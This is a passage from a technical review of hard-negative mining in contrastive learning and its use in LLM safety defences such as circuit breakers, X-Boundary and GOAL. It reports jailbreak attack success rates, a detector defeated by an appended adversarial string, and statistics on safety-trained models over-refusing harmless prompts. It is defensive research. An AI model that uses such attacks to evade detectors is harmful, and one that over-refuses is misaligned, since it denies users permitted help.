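In *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020) trace the collapse to the gradients of individual triplets. They analyse unit-length embeddings and a loss equivalent to InfoNCE with one negative and a temperature of 1. Each gradient step moves the positive toward the anchor, the negative away from the anchor, and the anchor toward the positive and away from the negative.

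The first problem comes from the scaling to length one. When two points are almost in the same place on a sphere, pushing one directly away from the other's direction mostly changes its length, and rescaling undoes that. Let S be the cosine similarity of the anchor to the positive (p) or the negative (n), and let β be the size of the step. If the positive and the negative lie in unrelated directions as seen from the anchor, a small step changes the similarities by about

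$$\Delta S_p = 2\beta\,(1 - S_p^2), \qquad \Delta S_n = -2\beta\,(1 - S_n^2)$$

Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.5 to the anchor and the negative 0.95, which makes this a hard triplet. The step raises the positive's similarity by 1.5β but lowers the negative's by only 0.195β, so it does little to correct the high negative similarity that made the triplet worth choosing.

The second problem is that training can't move points one by one. It changes weights that all inputs share, so pulling the anchor toward the positive tends to drag along anything close to the anchor, including a hard negative. Xuan and colleagues call this entanglement and model it by adding part of one change to the other:

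$$\Delta S_n^{\text{total}} = \Delta S_n + p\,S_p S_n\,\Delta S_p$$

The number p sets the strength of the entanglement, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. In the example, complete entanglement gives −0.195β + 0.475 × 1.5β, or about +0.52β, so the negative ends up closer to the anchor, although the loss is meant to separate them. This happens whenever p exceeds about 0.27.

If most triplets in a batch are like this, all similarities drift toward 1, which is total collapse. The entanglement formula is a simple model, and they did not measure p in a real network. But when they plotted the hard triplets of one batch during the first 12 training steps, the triplets moved toward similarities of 1, as predicted. Semi-hard selection avoided the collapse but hardly separated the hardest pairs, since it never trains on them.

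The remedy changes the loss only for hard triplets, those in which the negative is more similar to the anchor than the positive is. For these, the loss becomes just the negative's similarity to the anchor. This removes the pull toward the positive, which had been dragging the negative along. The push that moves the negative away from the anchor still loses much of its strength on the sphere, but nothing opposes it any more.

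With this loss, training on the hardest negatives no longer collapsed. The gain over semi-hard selection was largest on a dataset of hotel rooms, where the nearest stored photograph showed the right hotel 29.2% of the time, up from 18.8%. On photographs of cars, the corresponding score rose from 67.9% to 73.4%, and on birds, products and clothes it rose by one point or less. Photographs of one hotel can show quite different rooms, so the hotel dataset provides hard triplets throughout training, whereas the clothes dataset soon has few left.

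This offers another reason the hardest negatives worked for Hermans and colleagues. Their images came from short video tracks, in which many frames of a person look alike. So positives may have been close to their anchors from early in training, leaving few triplets in the wrong order.

### Batch size against dimension

Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem*, try to explain why the same selection method makes the network collapse in one paper and works in another. They prove that the loss on the hardest triplet measures, up to a constant factor, how far the current arrangement of embeddings is from the nearest arrangement in which every triplet has zero loss. Minimising that loss should therefore move the network toward this zero-loss arrangement, and the network collapses if the arrangement is a tiny cluster.

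No point has to move farther than the distance to that arrangement, so the diameter of the whole cloud of embeddings can shrink by at most twice that distance. This gives a lower bound on the final diameter:

$$\text{final diameter} \ \ge\ \text{initial diameter} - c \times \text{initial loss}$$

If the initial diameter is 10 and c is 2, an initial loss of 3 means the final diameter is at least 4, which rules out collapse. With an initial loss of 5, the lower bound is 0, so it no longer rules out collapse. A larger batch weakens the bound because it contains harder triplets, which raise the loss but leave the initial diameter about the same. Adding dimensions should strengthen it, since the initial diameter should increase by more than the loss does.

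In a preprint with the same title, Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) predict more bluntly that batch-hard selection should fail when the number of samples in a batch far exceeds the embedding dimension, and should work otherwise. FaceNet and the pedestrian networks both use 128-dimensional embeddings. FaceNet's batches of about 1,800 have about 14 samples per dimension, while Hermans and colleagues used batches of 72 or 128, which have at most one.

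Xu and colleagues tested this on a pedestrian dataset with an untrained network and 128-dimensional embeddings. They tried 20 batch compositions, from 4 images to 576, and trained three networks with each. As the batches grew, the diameter of the embeddings shrank until networks began to collapse. In a second experiment, they kept the batch at 32 images, varied the embedding dimension from 4 to 1,024, and found that collapse was more likely at low dimensions.

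The experiments support the prediction better than the proof does. The bound gives conditions that rule out collapse, but it doesn't show when collapse must happen. It also assumes that training ends at a nearby zero-loss arrangement, which may not be true for a real network.

A further weakness is the margin. Both experiments described here used a margin of zero, so a network that maps everything to one point has zero loss, because no negative is closer than any positive. With a positive margin, the collapsed network's loss on every triplet equals the margin. FaceNet used a margin of 0.2 and is supposed to have collapsed anyway, so the explanation also has to cover a case in which collapse does not give zero loss. The 2022 version acknowledges that a large margin could change the result.

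The two accounts are compatible. Xuan and colleagues describe what a hard triplet does to the network, and Xu and colleagues describe when a batch is likely to contain triplets hard enough to have that effect. The experiments by Xuan and colleagues can't distinguish between them. Training on the hardest negatives got stuck on birds, cars and hotels, which had many hard triplets early on. If those runs used the embedding sizes given with the main results, they also had two samples per embedding dimension, compared with one for products and clothes.

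Hard negatives can also prevent a different kind of collapse, called dimensional collapse. *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning* reports that it occurred when contrastive training lacked hard negatives or left the embeddings' lengths unconstrained. When training used suitably hard negatives and constrained the lengths, the embeddings reached the arrangement that the paper's theory identifies as optimal.

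### Sampling evenly by distance

Wu and colleagues try to avoid choosing a level of hardness. They have two objections to the hardest negatives. First, the push between two points acts along the line that joins them, and when the points are almost touching, small random errors in their positions can turn that line in any direction. Second, if the loss uses squared distances, the push weakens as the negative gets closer. In a triplet with the positive at 1.0 from the anchor and the negative at 0.2, the pull has a strength of 2.0 and the push only 0.4, so the points gather together. With plain distances, both have a strength of 1.

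They also find fault with semi-hard selection. It draws from a narrow band of distances, and once training has emptied that band, progress stops.

Their method draws negatives with a probability inversely proportional to how common their distance is. For points spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions, the density of the distance d between two of them is

$$q(d) \propto d^{\,n-2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}d^2\right)^{\frac{n-3}{2}}$$

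and a negative at distance d gets the weight 1/q(d), up to a fixed maximum. The maximum is essential. In 128 dimensions, a negative at a distance of 1.0 would otherwise have about 90 million times the weight of one at √2, and the few closest negatives would take over the training.

They compared selection methods on 120,053 product photographs from online listings, with networks trained from scratch. The scores are the percentage of queries whose nearest neighbour showed the same product:

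| Loss | Random | Semi-hard | Distance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise contrastive | 30.1 | 49.4 | 39.2 |
| Triplet, squared distances | – | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| Triplet, plain distances | – | 47.4 | 54.5 |
| Margin-based | 37.5 | 61.0 | 61.7 |

The margin-based loss is a variant of the contrastive loss. It uses a learned distance boundary between similar and dissimilar pairs, which starts at 1.2, and penalizes similar pairs that are less than 0.2 inside the boundary and dissimilar pairs that are less than 0.2 outside it. Unlike the ordinary contrastive loss, it stops pulling similar items together once they are close enough.

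Moving from random to semi-hard selection improves results by 19 points with the contrastive loss and 24 with the margin-based loss, which supports the claim that selection matters at least as much as the loss. But once selection is reasonable, the loss matters more. With semi-hard selection, switching from the triplet loss to the margin-based loss adds at least 11 points, while switching from semi-hard to distance-weighted selection adds less than one point with the margin-based loss and at most seven with a triplet loss.

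The contrastive loss performed worse with distance-weighted selection, which Wu and colleagues attribute to not having found good settings for it. The comparison doesn't include the hardest negatives, so it isn't direct evidence on the dispute between FaceNet and Hermans and colleagues.

### What makes an example hard in safety training

In face recognition, an easy triplet has zero loss. A harmful request can be easy for a language model in a different sense, because the model already refuses it. Simko and colleagues point out that the hidden states for such requests may reveal little about the model's dangerous behavior.

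The loss on such a request is not zero, however, because the new and old copies of the model are identical before training starts. The circuit-breaker push term therefore begins at its maximum value for every harmful text, whether or not the model would have refused. Unlike an easy triplet in face recognition, which teaches the network nothing, an easy request in safety training can do harm by teaching the model to move away from the states that lead to a refusal. Circuit breakers avoid this by dropping the request and training on the harmful answer alone.

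Circuit breakers also begin with an extreme version of the first problem that Xuan and colleagues describe. The old and new states form a dissimilar pair with a cosine similarity of 1, where the gradient of the push term is zero. Training evidently starts anyway. Rounding errors probably separate the states slightly, and an optimiser such as Adam can take full-sized steps even on a tiny gradient.

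By contrast, at the start of training the triplet defence's loss on every harmful text exceeds its margin of 1,500, unless the text's state equals the batch average. But its benign half pushes each harmless state away from the average of the harmful states, so it can miss hard negatives. The average can be far away even when one harmful state is close. Suppose three harmful states lie in the same direction from a harmless state that has not moved, at distances of 100, 600 and 800. Their average is 500 away, which just meets the benign margin of 500, so the loss is 0. Batch-hard selection would use the state at 100 and give a loss of 400. Simko and colleagues leave other choices of positive and negative to future work.

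Entanglement should matter in safety training too, since harmful and harmless texts share the same weights. It probably affects harmless prompts whose states lie close to harmful ones, which fits the garbled answers to borderline prompts. Xuan and colleagues' remedy, which drops the pull toward the positive whenever a triplet is hard, would be risky here. In the benign triplet, the positive is the harmless text's own old state, so the remedy would remove that pull from the harmless states that had drifted farthest toward the harmful average.

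The theory of Xu and colleagues would predict no collapse in the triplet defence, because each training batch has 16 texts, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama 3 8B hidden state. This is an inference from a theory about image networks, and it depends on what counts as a sample. If every token counts, 16 texts of 200 tokens give 3,200 samples per layer, still fewer than 4,096. With 1,000 tokens each, they give 16,000, or about four per dimension. The states may also vary along far fewer than 4,096 directions, which would further raise the number of samples per dimension.

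The prediction is also weak because the triplet defence doesn't train on the hardest triplet in each batch, uses large margins, and measures distances partly from frozen states. The frozen states protect against total collapse more firmly than the ratio of samples to dimensions does.

### Generating hard harmful examples

In the second version of their defence, Simko and colleagues produce hard examples instead of searching for them. During training, a small extra module alters the model's hidden states so that the model gives the harmful answer it would otherwise withhold. The defence then trains on these altered states, which make up 30% of the harmful states in training. The researchers also keep retraining the module so that it continues to find weaknesses as the model improves.

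Simko and colleagues call this adversarial hard negative mining, and they define a hard negative as a harmful state that closely resembles a harmless one. But training rewards the module for drawing out harmful answers, not for making states resemble harmless ones. The examples are hard because the model fails on them, and the paper doesn't show whether they are also close to harmless states.

The ablation study compares the full triplet defence without these examples (A3) and with them (A4). These are the two triplet versions whose attack success rates on Llama 3 8B appeared earlier. In number of harmful requests, the results are:

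| Attack and judge | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack, StrongREJECT | 5 of 41 (12.2%) | 2 of 41 (4.9%) |
| Embedding attack, HarmBench | 27 of 41 (65.9%) | 31 of 41 (75.6%) |
| REINFORCE-GCG, StrongREJECT | 0 of 80 (0%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench | 0 of 80 (0%) | 3 of 80 (3.75%) |

Only the first row favours the hard examples. GCG failed against both versions according to both judges. Simko and colleagues conclude that A4 performs best, which is true for embedding attacks if StrongREJECT's scores are reliable. The two versions differ by at most four requests in any row, so chance could explain all the differences.

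If we average over the six embedding-attack settings instead of counting only the most harmful result, A3 and A4 have almost the same success rate according to HarmBench (23.8% and 24.4%).

If the pattern is real, a plausible explanation is that the module alters vectors inside the model, which resembles an embedding attack more than a text attack. Training against it should therefore help most with embedding attacks. It also replaces 30% of the ordinary harmful states, and those states may be better preparation for text attacks. The judges' disagreement would make sense if A4's answers more often began as though the model were complying and then became incoherent, since HarmBench's classifier seems sensitive to the opening words.

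The hard examples did not clearly harm the model's abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems was 74.3% for A3 and 74.9% for A4, and MMLU scores were 63.9% and 63.4%. The defence also generalised slightly better to translated and randomly capitalised requests when measured by cosine distance, with a ratio of 0.70 instead of 0.66, while the Euclidean ratio stayed at 0.80. The drawback is that training with the module takes up to 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

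Simko and colleagues compared training with 30% generated examples to training with none. They didn't test other percentages or vary how hard the examples were, for instance by limiting how far the module could move a state. In metric learning, whether training worked at all depended on whether the examples were moderately or extremely hard. Simko and colleagues' experiment can't show whether safety training has a similar threshold, or on which side of it 30% lies.

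### Adding hard harmless examples

Training a detector on a language model's hidden states is a cleaner test because it leaves the model unchanged. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise harmful requests from a model's hidden states. The training used no contrastive loss, but it had a familiar problem with easy examples.

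Jailbreaks often wrap a harmful request in standard text, such as a role-play scenario. The first detector was trained on unwrapped requests and reacted to both the wrapper and the request inside. When Bosco and Srinivasan put harmless but alarming-sounding prompts into similar wrappers, the detector flagged 78% of them as harmful.

They then added wrapped harmless prompts to the training data as negatives. Both classes now contained the wrapper, so the detector could no longer use it to tell them apart. The share of wrapped harmless prompts it flagged fell from 78% to 0%, and it still flagged every harmful request, wrapped or not. However, if the test used the same wrappers as training, the detector may have learned to ignore only those wrappers.

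The added examples improved the treatment of harmless prompts but did not change the success rate of attacks, because both detectors already caught every wrapped harmful request. The method failed at one of the two places where Bosco and Srinivasan read the hidden states of a model with a mixed architecture, so they kept the original detector for that model.

The added examples also did not protect against attacks aimed at the detector itself. On another model, Bosco and Srinivasan searched for a string of text that lowered the detector's average score over all tokens. Appending it to harmful requests cut the share the detector flagged from 100% to 0%. They fixed this without new training examples by giving the most harmful-looking tokens more weight in the score, so added text could no longer dilute them.

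Hard harmless examples are less clearly a good choice when training changes the model itself. With RMU, closely related harmless texts seemed to reteach the model what it was meant to forget. Training a detector doesn't change the model, so the detector can learn from harmless examples very close to the harmful ones without that risk.

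## False negatives and harmless prompts that look harmful

A hard negative helps training only if it is a true negative. If the loss pushes apart two items that belong together, the pair is a false negative, and every training step on it makes the network worse. Here the term always means such a pair, although in other fields it means a missed case, such as a harmful text that a detector lets through.

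### Where false negatives come from

FaceNet was trained on photographs labeled with people's names, so false negatives occurred only where a name was wrong. Training without labels routinely produces them. With ten equally common classes, about a tenth of randomly chosen negatives belong to the anchor's own class, so an anchor with 510 negatives has about 51 false ones.

In *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to test the effect of false negatives. They trained one network with negatives from all the photographs and another with negatives only from other classes, which removed the false negatives. A simple classifier was more accurate with the second network's embeddings.

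Search engines have the same problem for a different reason. A training set for search pairs each query with a few passages that annotators marked as relevant. Annotators can't read millions of passages for every query, so many relevant ones stay unmarked, and training treats them as negatives. *ARHN* (2026), which relabels such data with open language models, describes the result as conflicting gradients. If two similar passages answer a query equally well but only one is marked, training pulls that one toward the query and pushes the other away.

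### Correcting for them without finding them

Chuang and colleagues also devised a correction that doesn't need to know which negatives are false. It needs only the class prior ρ, the chance that a random item shares the anchor's class. The distribution p of random items is then a mixture of items from the anchor's class, p⁺, and items from other classes, p⁻:

$$p = \rho\,p^{+} + (1-\rho)\,p^{-} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^{-} = \frac{p - \rho\,p^{+}}{1-\rho}$$

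In InfoNCE, each negative contributes a weight of exp(s/τ) to the denominator, where s is its cosine similarity to the anchor and τ is the temperature. Ideally, the average weight would cover only true negatives. By the formula above, that average is

$$\bar w^{-} = \frac{\bar w - \rho\,\bar w^{+}}{1-\rho}$$

Here w̄ is the average weight of random items, which training already computes, and w̄⁺ is the average weight of items from the anchor's class, estimated from altered copies of the anchor. The debiased loss replaces the sum over N negatives with N times w̄⁻.

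Suppose ρ is 0.1 and an anchor has ten negatives. Nine are from other classes and have a similarity of 0 to the anchor. The tenth is a false negative from the anchor's own class, with a similarity of 0.8. At a temperature of 0.5, the nine true negatives have a weight of 1 each and the false negative has a weight of 4.95, so it receives 35% of the total push. The average weight of all ten is 1.395. Subtracting 0.1 × 4.95 leaves 0.9, and dividing by 0.9 gives 1, the average for the true negatives alone. If the positive also has a similarity of 0.8, the correction lowers the loss from 1.34 to 1.10, the value it would have with ten true negatives.

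The corrected average is exact here because this batch contains the expected number of false negatives. With none, it would be 0.56, and with two, it would be 1.44. Such errors shrink as the number of negatives grows. In an unlucky batch the estimate could be negative, which would leave the logarithm undefined, so Chuang and colleagues set a floor at the smallest value the true average can take.

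The loss still pushes the false negative away, but the subtracted term pulls the known positives closer. On average, this pull cancels the push on the anchor's class as a whole.

The correction raised accuracy by 4.26 points on STL10, another image set with ten classes. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where only about 1% of negatives are false, it raised accuracy from 73.6% to 74.6%. For sentence embeddings, it helped on four of six tasks.

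A single value of ρ suits data in which all classes are about equally common. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models*, worked with chest X-rays, where each of the common findings appears in 10% to 25% of the reports and many others are rare. A value that suits an enlarged heart overcorrects for a rare type of collapsed lung. They therefore estimated ρ separately for each report, using the probability a language model assigned to its text.

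### Harder selection finds more of them

The items closest to an anchor are the most informative negatives, but they are also the most likely to belong to the anchor's class. In the example above, a random draw selects a false negative 10% of the time. This rises to 35% if the chance of selecting an item is proportional to its weight, and to 73% if it is proportional to the square of the weight.

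*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method built around this trade-off. Each negative counts in proportion to its weight raised to a power β, so β controls how strongly the method favors hard negatives. A correction from Chuang and colleagues removes the expected share of false negatives. When β is 0, the method applies only this correction.

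When the positives were altered copies of the same image, increasing β did not always improve the embeddings. Robinson and colleagues then used labels to choose other images of the same class as positives, and left the negatives unchanged. With these positives, accuracy rose with β until it levelled off, which suggests that hard negatives as such were not the problem. Altered copies of one dog are a poor sample of all dogs, so the correction for false negatives misses many of them, and a large β puts most of the weight on the ones it misses.

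A further comparison on STL10 supports this. Hard selection alone and the correction alone gave similar accuracy, and combining them gave the highest. With 510 negatives, the combined method beat standard training by 7.3 points and the best version of the correction alone by 3.2. On CIFAR-10, the combined method's small advantage disappeared as the number of negatives grew.

### Relabelling search data

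When the items are texts, a language model can read them and decide which negatives are false. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with 1.6 million query–passage pairs from 15 datasets. Dropping eight of the datasets made the collection 2.35 times smaller, yet the search model trained on it improved by 1.0 point on BEIR, a group of search tests. The score, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results.

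Researchers who suspected false negatives used a cascade of language-model prompts to look for them among the hard negatives. Turning the passages that the language models judged relevant into positives improved two search models by 0.7 to 1.4 points on BEIR and by 1.7 to 1.8 points on AIR-Bench, which tests search on material the search models had not trained for.

A remedy that takes less compute is to discard any negative whose embedding lies very close to a positive. As Wang and colleagues point out, this also discards valuable hard negatives, which resemble the positive but really are different. A judge that reads the passages can in principle tell false negatives from hard negatives, because it does not rely on the embeddings that training is meant to fix.

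### Mislabelled and missing texts in safety training

Circuit breakers push apart the old and new hidden states of every text in the harmful set. If someone has put a harmless text there by mistake, its two states are a false negative in the strict sense, because they should have stayed together.

A borderline prompt can be affected in the same way even if it isn't in the training data. For example, the harmful set might contain instructions for making methamphetamine, while no training text asks what the drug does to the body. The loss never forms a pair for that question, but the question's hidden states lie near those of the harmful texts, so training that moves the harmful texts' states can move the question's states too. Relabelling can't fix this gap in coverage because there is no wrong label to correct.

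The correction for false negatives could also be applied to mislabelled texts. If a share ε of the harmful set is actually harmless, the average push over the set is too large by ε times the average push on harmless text. Subtracting that amount, estimated on texts known to be harmless, means pulling harmless states back toward their old positions, which the retain term already does. If ε is 12%, the pull would need only 12% of the weight of the push, and circuit breakers weight the two terms equally by the end of training. But the pull protects mislabelled texts only if the retain set contains similar texts, so both problems require borderline examples in the retain set.

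### Label errors in WildGuardMix

RepBend and the triplet defence both take harmful examples from WildGuardMix, and human annotators have checked some of its labels. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that the annotators agreed with the original label on 72.5% of the prompts they checked. They judged 12.3% to be harmless although the dataset labels them harmful, and 15.2% to be harmful although it labels them harmless. The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the prompts with each original label, but all three figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all the prompts checked.

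If half of the prompts in this check were labeled harmful, the annotators would have considered about a quarter of those harmless. That is an upper estimate of the damage to safety training, for two reasons. The comparison counts the annotators' uncertain verdicts as firm ones. The annotators also judged prompts, whereas the push term acts largely on the answers, and a harmful answer belongs in the harmful set even if someone might have asked the question innocently.

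The opposite error, labeling a harmful text as harmless, may matter as much because the text can end up in the retain set, where training preserves the states it should change. Annotators overturned harmless labels more often for prompts written as jailbreaks (18.7%) than for plain ones (7.0%), which makes sense because jailbreaks are meant to look innocent.

### X-Boundary: separating refusals from borderline prompts

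Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, set out to protect borderline prompts while defending against multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Their method keeps the push term of circuit breakers and the Euclidean retain term. It adds borderline prompts with helpful answers to the retain set, and a third loss that compares two different texts:

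$$L_{\text{sep}} = \max\left(0,\ \cos(h'_r,\ h_q)\right)$$

Here h′ᵣ is the new hidden state for a refusal of a harmful request, and h_q is the frozen model's hidden state for a borderline prompt with a helpful answer. The loss is zero once the two states are perpendicular.

Moving refusals is a way to separate harmful text from borderline text. Lu and colleagues argue that the push term, together with the refusals in the retain set, sends most harmful states to where refusals already are, so if refusals are far from borderline prompts, harmful states will be too. The retain term also pulls refusals toward their old positions, so it works against the separation loss wherever refusals and borderline prompts started out close. On Llama 3 8B, the weight of the separation loss falls from 10 to 4 over 180 steps, while the weight of the retain term rises from 0 to 6.

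The borderline prompts come from OR-Bench, a large synthetic collection, and GPT-4o wrote the answers. Lu and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped with the OR-Bench test set. They used 500 prompts for Llama, 200 for Mistral 7B, 100 for Qwen2.5 7B and 50 for Qwen2.5 14B.

The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. The first three columns are success rates of multi-turn attacks, and the other four are refusal rates on harmless prompts:

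| Training | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 19.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 42.3 | 22.0 | 57.3 |
| Preference training | 17.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 17.3 | 41.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.5 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 35.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 52.0 |
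| X-Boundary | 16.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 |

Preference training teaches the model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, and gradient ascent makes harmful answers less likely word by word. Like fine-tuning on refusals, neither method uses a loss on hidden states, yet all three raise over-refusal on every test. Over-refusal is therefore a side effect of safety training in general. Circuit breakers cause the most over-refusal on OR-Bench, and fine-tuning on refusals causes the most on the other three tests.

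A model trained with X-Boundary stops ActorAttack exactly as often as one trained with circuit breakers, but it refuses 8% of OR-Bench prompts, while the circuit-breaker model refuses 36%. The undefended model also refuses 8%. On PHTest, the X-Boundary model still refuses twice as often as the undefended model. General abilities hardly change. Llama's score falls from 68.3% to 67.9% on MMLU and from 79.1% to 78.7% on GSM8K.

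These figures count refusals only, so they may miss prompts that a defended model answers with garbled text.

### How much comes from the data and how much from the loss

X-Boundary changes both the data and the loss, and Lu and colleagues tested the two changes in turn. Averaged over the four tests of over-refusal, the refusal rates were:

| Model | Undefended | Circuit breakers | With borderline data | With separation loss too |
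|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 34.8% | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 31.0% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1% | 45.6% | 28.2% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.8% | 47.8% | – | 7.8% |

On the three models with a full comparison, the added data account for 60% to 75% of the improvement. On OR-Bench itself, they account for an even larger share. Llama's refusal rate falls from 36.0% to 11.7% with the added data alone, and to 8.0% with both the data and the loss. These percentages are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, so the drop from 11.7% to 8.0% would be 11 prompts.

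The training prompts come from the same source as the OR-Bench test, so results on that test make the added data look more effective than it is. The separation loss matters more on XSTest and OKTest, which consist of handwritten prompts. On Qwen2.5 7B, the added data lowered refusals on XSTest only from 20.4% to 18.0% and slightly raised them on OKTest. With the separation loss, refusals fell to 10.4% on XSTest and 16.7% on OKTest. For borderline prompts unlike those in training, a loss that moves refusals away from a whole region seems to give better protection than individual examples in the retain set.

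The added data can also weaken the defence. On Mistral, it raised RedQueen's success rate from 11.5% to 30.0%, and the separation loss brought the rate back down to 13.5%. RMU had a similar problem with closely related harmless texts. Lu and colleagues report that with 500 borderline examples and no separation loss, attacks succeeded almost as often as before training. If the comparison above used the 500 examples chosen for Llama, this result must come from another model, because ActorAttack succeeded only 15% of the time in that comparison.

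X-Boundary also worked on two models trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, where circuit breakers had less effect. On the Llama version, ActorAttack succeeded 83.5% of the time without a defence, 77.5% with circuit breakers and 34.0% with X-Boundary. X-Boundary's reported over-refusal rates are the same for both models on all four tests, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

### Mislabelled or missing?

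Most of this evidence points to a gap in coverage. Adding the borderline data removed most of the extra refusals while the harmful set and its labels stayed the same. Lu and colleagues also measured the angle between the average hidden states for borderline prompts before and after training. Adding borderline prompts to the retain set reduced this angle, and the separation loss reduced it further, so the borderline states had been moving along with the harmful ones. None of the harmful texts came from WildGuardMix, so its label errors can't explain the 36%.

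Label errors could still contribute to over-refusal. To defend against multi-turn attacks, Lu and colleagues collected harmful answers by attacking another chatbot and keeping those that HarmBench's classifier marked as harmful. Adding these answers raised Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench from 14.3% to 36.0%. The answers may lie closer to borderline text than blunt requests do. But any harmless answer that the classifier wrongly marked as harmful also entered the harmful set, and borderline examples in the retain set would offset such errors as well as fill gaps. None of these studies corrected the harmful set's labels and retrained with nothing else changed, which would separate the two explanations.

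### Do borderline prompts look harmful to the model?

If a model can't tell borderline prompts from harmful ones, no training loss can protect the borderline prompts without weakening the defence against harmful ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, suggest that models struggle to tell them apart. They trained classifiers on the hidden states of 100 malicious and 100 ordinary prompts. The classifiers separated these well at nearly all layers, but treated borderline prompts from OR-Bench much like the malicious ones.

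The ordinary prompts behind that result were easy negatives, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise alarming words. Bosco and Srinivasan's detector made the same kind of mistake until they added hard harmless examples. X-Boundary's results suggest that the hidden states may well contain the difference between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful, even though these classifiers did not use it.

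Because of this overlap, Zhang and colleagues give each harmful text a smaller share of the push the more its hidden state resembles the average for borderline prompts. This reverses hard-example selection, because the texts nearest the boundary count least. On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate of attacks was 7.5% with circuit breakers and 8.6% with the new method. On the hard part of OR-Bench, the model refused 74.2% of prompts with circuit breakers and 39.0% with the new method. The undefended model refused 65.2% in this test and X-Boundary 64.6%, so circuit breakers seem to do much less harm here than in the measurements by Lu and colleagues.

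The improvement may not come from the weighting alone. In Zhang and colleagues' published formula, the weights in a batch add up to 1, and the loss is then divided by the batch size again. With batches of four, this makes the push about a quarter as strong as in circuit breakers, which alone could reduce over-refusal. They also changed the refusals in the retain set so that each follows the beginning of a harmful answer instead of coming straight after the request.

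### GOAL: harmful examples pull borderline ones along

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the latest account of over-refusal, examines both gradients and hidden states. It plots the last-token states of harmful and borderline prompts in Llama 2 7B. The two groups are visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 and overlap more and more in deeper layers. The plots show only two directions out of thousands, so the groups may remain separate in the others. Still, they suggest that the model has the information to distinguish the groups by layer 13 and makes less use of it in later layers.

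Chen and colleagues then asked what happens to a borderline prompt when the model trains on refusing harmful ones. Let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer, so a larger m means a stronger tendency to refuse. A small training step on harmful examples, with learning rate η, changes it by

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\ \bar g_{\text{harmful}}\rangle$$

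The first gradient is for refusing the borderline prompt, the second is for answering it, and the third is the average gradient of the harmful examples. The angle brackets denote the dot product. Suppose the model has only two weights, and the harmful gradient is (1, 0), the refusing gradient is (0.6, 0.3) and the helpful gradient is (0.2, 0.7). Because of the gap in coverage, the step raises m by 0.4η without using the borderline prompt, even though every label is correct.

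Harmful examples all have similar refusals as their targets, and their gradients concentrate in a few directions. Ten directions extracted from 200 harmful examples contained 82% to 89% of the average harmful gradient on three models. For 70% to 84% of borderline prompts, the pull toward refusal within those ten directions was strong enough to outweigh any effect of the other directions. The formula predicted the actual change in m only loosely, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.37. Chen and colleagues don't claim that this pull is the only cause of over-refusal.

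The proposed remedy, GOAL, fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 borderline prompts, each with the right kind of answer. Unlike X-Boundary, it trains directly on what the model writes. It adds two components to this standard fine-tuning.

One is a projection. Before each step, GOAL removes the part of every borderline example's gradient that lies in the ten refusal directions. In the small example, the refusal direction is the first coordinate, so the helpful gradient changes from (0.2, 0.7) to (0, 0.7). A step along the original gradient lowers m by 0.20η, while a step along the projected gradient lowers it by 0.28η. The harmful gradient is unchanged, so harmful examples still push the model toward refusal, but the borderline examples now counteract this more effectively.

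The other component is a contrastive loss on the final layer. It compares each harmful or borderline prompt with up to 64 stored states from each group. It pulls states in the same group toward a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 and pushes states in different groups toward 0.25 or less, with more force on pairs further from these targets. This is close to classical metric learning, and it risks class collapse because it draws together borderline prompts that may have nothing in common except that they sound alarming. GOAL gives the loss a weight of only 0.1, and scores on four general multiple-choice tests barely changed.

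Chen and colleagues measured how often each version complied with harmless requests. These are averages over five tests of over-refusal:

| Version | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.7% | 61.9% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| With contrastive loss only | 80.6% | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| With projection only | 82.8% | 87.4% | 86.8% |
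| GOAL (both) | 85.7% | 90.9% | 89.7% |

On the Llama models, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for more than four fifths of the total gain. It used only a small, correctly labelled dataset in which one example in five was borderline, so the gain again seems to come from filling a gap in coverage. Fine-tuning helped Gemma much less, and it slightly reduced compliance on the hard part of OR-Bench.

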